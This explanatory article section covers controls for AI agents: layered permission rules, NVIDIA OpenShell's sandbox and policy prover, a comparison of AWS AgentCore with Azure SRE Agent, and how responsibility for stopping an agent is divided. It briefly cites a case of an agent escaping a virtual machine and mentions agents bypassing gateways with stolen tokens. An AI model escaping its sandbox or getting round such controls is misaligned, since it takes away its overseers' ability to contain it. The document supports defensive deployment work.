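| Action log | Common fields and protected storage | Which events a person reviews |
| Kill switch | A stop signal and its delivery | How many refused payments trigger a stop |

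Some rules still have to apply to everyone. If C is the set of actions the company permits for any agent and T is the set the team permits for its own, the agent can take only the actions in

C ∩ T

A team can therefore tighten the company's rules but can't loosen them. In Podala Narasimha's example, a company-wide rule prevents agents that manage software on Kubernetes from deleting running applications, reducing them to zero copies or changing the areas that control the cluster. Kubernetes enforces the rule, so it still applies if an agent uses a stolen token to bypass the usual gateway. A team could add a stricter rule, such as a minimum of three copies for its own application.

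Under the compromise, teams can still make mistakes in their own rules. Forty teams that each write rules for four controls produce 160 sets of rules. If 5% of the sets contain an error, there are again eight faulty sets on average, which the platform would enforce as written. The platform team can offer safe defaults and test cases, but it may not know enough about accounting to realise that a €400 renewal is a new contract.

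It also has to tell the other teams what they can depend on. AI Engineer recommends specifying who can use the service, its limits, what happens when it fails and whom to contact first. Otherwise the accounts team may assume that payments are blocked when the approval service is down, even though they still go through.

### How OpenShell works

NVIDIA's open-source OpenShell divides the work similarly. Abdollahi and colleagues describe four main components, which would handle the invoice agent as follows.

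1. The accounts team creates the agent through the gateway, the central service and the only component that users deal with. The team supplies the agent's rules and the credentials it may use.
2. The compute driver, which sets up the machines, starts a sandbox for the agent and a supervisor to check its requests. These can run in two separate containers. The driver blocks every network path out of the sandbox except the one to the supervisor.
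3. Inside the sandbox, a small program known as the broker starts the agent. It uses Landlock to limit which folders the agent can reach.
4. When the agent tries to look up a purchase order, the broker intercepts the connection and passes it to the supervisor.
5. The supervisor compares the request with the rules. If it passes, the supervisor adds the real credential, opens the connection and relays the answer.

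According to NVIDIA's *OpenShell*, the supervisor can also inspect the contents of some kinds of traffic, so it could let the agent read vendor records in the accounting software but not change them. One gateway can manage many sandboxes and give each team a separate workspace with its own permissions and services.

OpenShell also has a policy prover, which uses formal logic to check whether a set of rules permits anything beyond a boundary that the operator has chosen. It either proves that the rules stay within the boundary or finds an action that would exceed it. For example, the boundary might forbid any agent in accounts from changing a supplier's bank details. If a new connection to the accounting software would permit such a change, the prover could show that change to the person reviewing the rules, which is more useful than a warning that the rules look risky. However, the prover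 can check only the permissions that its model includes, and it can't check whether the operator chose a sensible boundary.

According to NVIDIA, the current version of OpenShell can update network rules and revoke credentials while an agent runs, but it can't change file and process rules after it creates the sandbox. A company that finds an overly broad file rule in forty deployments therefore has to recreate all of those deployments' sandboxes.

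A shared platform also lets a company repair a design once for every team. In what appears to be an earlier layout, NVIDIA put the supervisor inside the sandbox with the agent. The layout that Abdollahi and colleagues describe puts them in separate containers. A company with forty homemade versions of the earlier design would have had to make that change forty times. The two containers may still share an operating system, a weakness that Abdollahi and colleagues avoid by giving the supervisor its own virtual machine.

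OpenShell cannot supply all four controls alone. For the invoice agent, integration also requires the payment service to check each amount, record completed payments and reject requests from stopped tasks.

### Two cloud services compared

Cloud providers also sell these controls as part of larger services. Amazon Web Services (AWS) offers Amazon Bedrock AgentCore, a platform where customers run their own agents. Microsoft's Azure SRE Agent is a finished agent that runs on a platform Microsoft built. Because the two products serve different purposes, this section compares their designs and does not judge which is better.

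| Control | Amazon Bedrock AgentCore | Azure SRE Agent |
|---|---|---|
| Sandbox | A microVM for each user session | A microVM for each agent, with outgoing connections blocked by default |
| Credentials | Token exchange on behalf of a signed-in user, and managed credentials for services such as GitHub and Stripe | Single-use handles that a proxy outside the sandbox turns into short-lived credentials |
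| Action records | A view of each step in the agent's workflow | A requirement to connect each important effect with the requester, the authority, the data and the evidence |

AWS gives every user session its own microVM, even when two people use the same agent, which makes it simpler to keep their leftover files apart. Microsoft gives each agent one microVM and separates the agent's users by role. Readers can only observe the agent, operators can manage shared settings, and only administrators can approve highly privileged actions. Microsoft's arrangement suits a team that investigates an incident together.

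AWS's statement that agent code can't escape the microVM is better understood as a design goal than a guarantee, because Abdollahi and colleagues cite a case in which an agent escaped a virtual machine.

For credentials, AWS lets an agent act for a signed-in user without repeatedly asking for consent, and it works with sign-in systems that companies already use, such as Okta and Microsoft Entra ID. Microsoft's handles are narrower because each is tied to a single operation, but that is easier to do for one product than for anything an AWS customer might build.

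The workflow view described in AWS's *Amazon Bedrock AgentCore Documentation* helps a developer follow what an agent did. Microsoft's requirement is closer to what an auditor needs. But it comes from a list of questions for reviewing a platform, and Microsoft doesn't publish a sample record that answers them.

Customers of either product should practice stopping an agent. In AgentCore, they should include a test of whether a token the platform exchanged before the session ended still works afterward. Microsoft's account describes no stop procedure, but because its handles are single-use, the sandbox holds little authority to revoke.

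A customer that builds forty deployments on either company's services may find it hard to leave. AWS's AgentCore supports agents built with LangGraph, CrewAI and other frameworks, as well as models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, so a customer can change models without leaving the platform. Switching to another platform would still mean moving credentials, rules and log searches. Open-source software such as OpenShell gives a company more control over that move, but the company has to run the software itself or pay someone who can.

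### Who is responsible for which control

When several organisations are involved, each can easily assume that another has dealt with a problem. Under OpenAI's guide, whoever deploys an agent remains responsible for the outcome. Responsibility for operating the controls depends on who runs the agent.

| Task | Company runs the agent | Provider runs the agent platform |
|---|---|---|
| Operate the model | Model provider | Provider |
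| Isolate the agent and secure its infrastructure | Company | Mostly the provider |
| Protect stored credentials | Company | Provider, for those it stores |
| Choose the users, data and applications | Company | Company |
| Decide what authority the agent has and when it needs approval | Company | Company |

The company remains responsible for a connection it operates, even if a provider's agent sends the request. OpenAI sells both models and agents, so it benefits from a rule that makes its customers responsible for the outcome. The rule is reasonable for business decisions, since only the accounts department knows that renewing a subscription isn't part of the invoice agent's job. It is less reasonable when the provider's isolation fails, because the customer usually can't inspect that isolation.

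The Singapore Consensus's companion report, by Bengio and colleagues, divides the work in more detail, setting out ten principles and assigning duties under each. Four of them correspond closely to the four controls.

| Principle | Agent developer | Deployer | Cloud platform |
|---|---|---|---|
| Least privilege | Limit permissions to the current task and check access before each tool call | Set the points that need new authorisation | Provide isolated environments |
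| Traceable identity | Build the system that issues credentials | Manage credentials throughout their life | Tie credentials to a trusted environment, so that stolen copies don't work elsewhere |
| Auditability | Record tool calls, results and reasoning | Protect the logs and set alerts | No separate duty |
| Interruptibility | Build stop controls outside the agent's reasoning loop | Decide when to intervene | No separate duty |

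The remaining principles cover testing before release (validated deployment), withstanding attacks (adversarial resilience) and preventing agents from causing failures in one another (multi-agent stability). They also cover checking that a running agent still behaves as it did when the company approved it (runtime assurance), making its decisions understandable (legibility) and human oversight. Cloud platforms have separate duties under only four of the ten principles: least privilege, traceable identity, adversarial resilience and runtime assurance.

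Bengio and colleagues describe their findings as exploratory, and the principles are not law. They also say that many duties are shared because no single organisation controls the whole system. For example, if several agents work together, whoever operates the software that coordinates them has to keep their logs consistent.

The division of responsibility is less clear for stopping an agent. Whoever controls the execution environment is responsible for reversing the agent's effects on it when necessary, and that may be the deployer, the platform provider or both. Sharing this responsibility is risky during an incident. Anthropic and Irregular's misunderstanding about internet access, for example, went unnoticed for months.

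A company can avoid some of this confusion by naming one owner for each step before it deploys an agent. For the invoice agent, the accounts manager could be responsible for ordering a stop, the cloud provider for ending the microVM within a minute of the order, and the payment service's operator for blocking any payment still in the queue.
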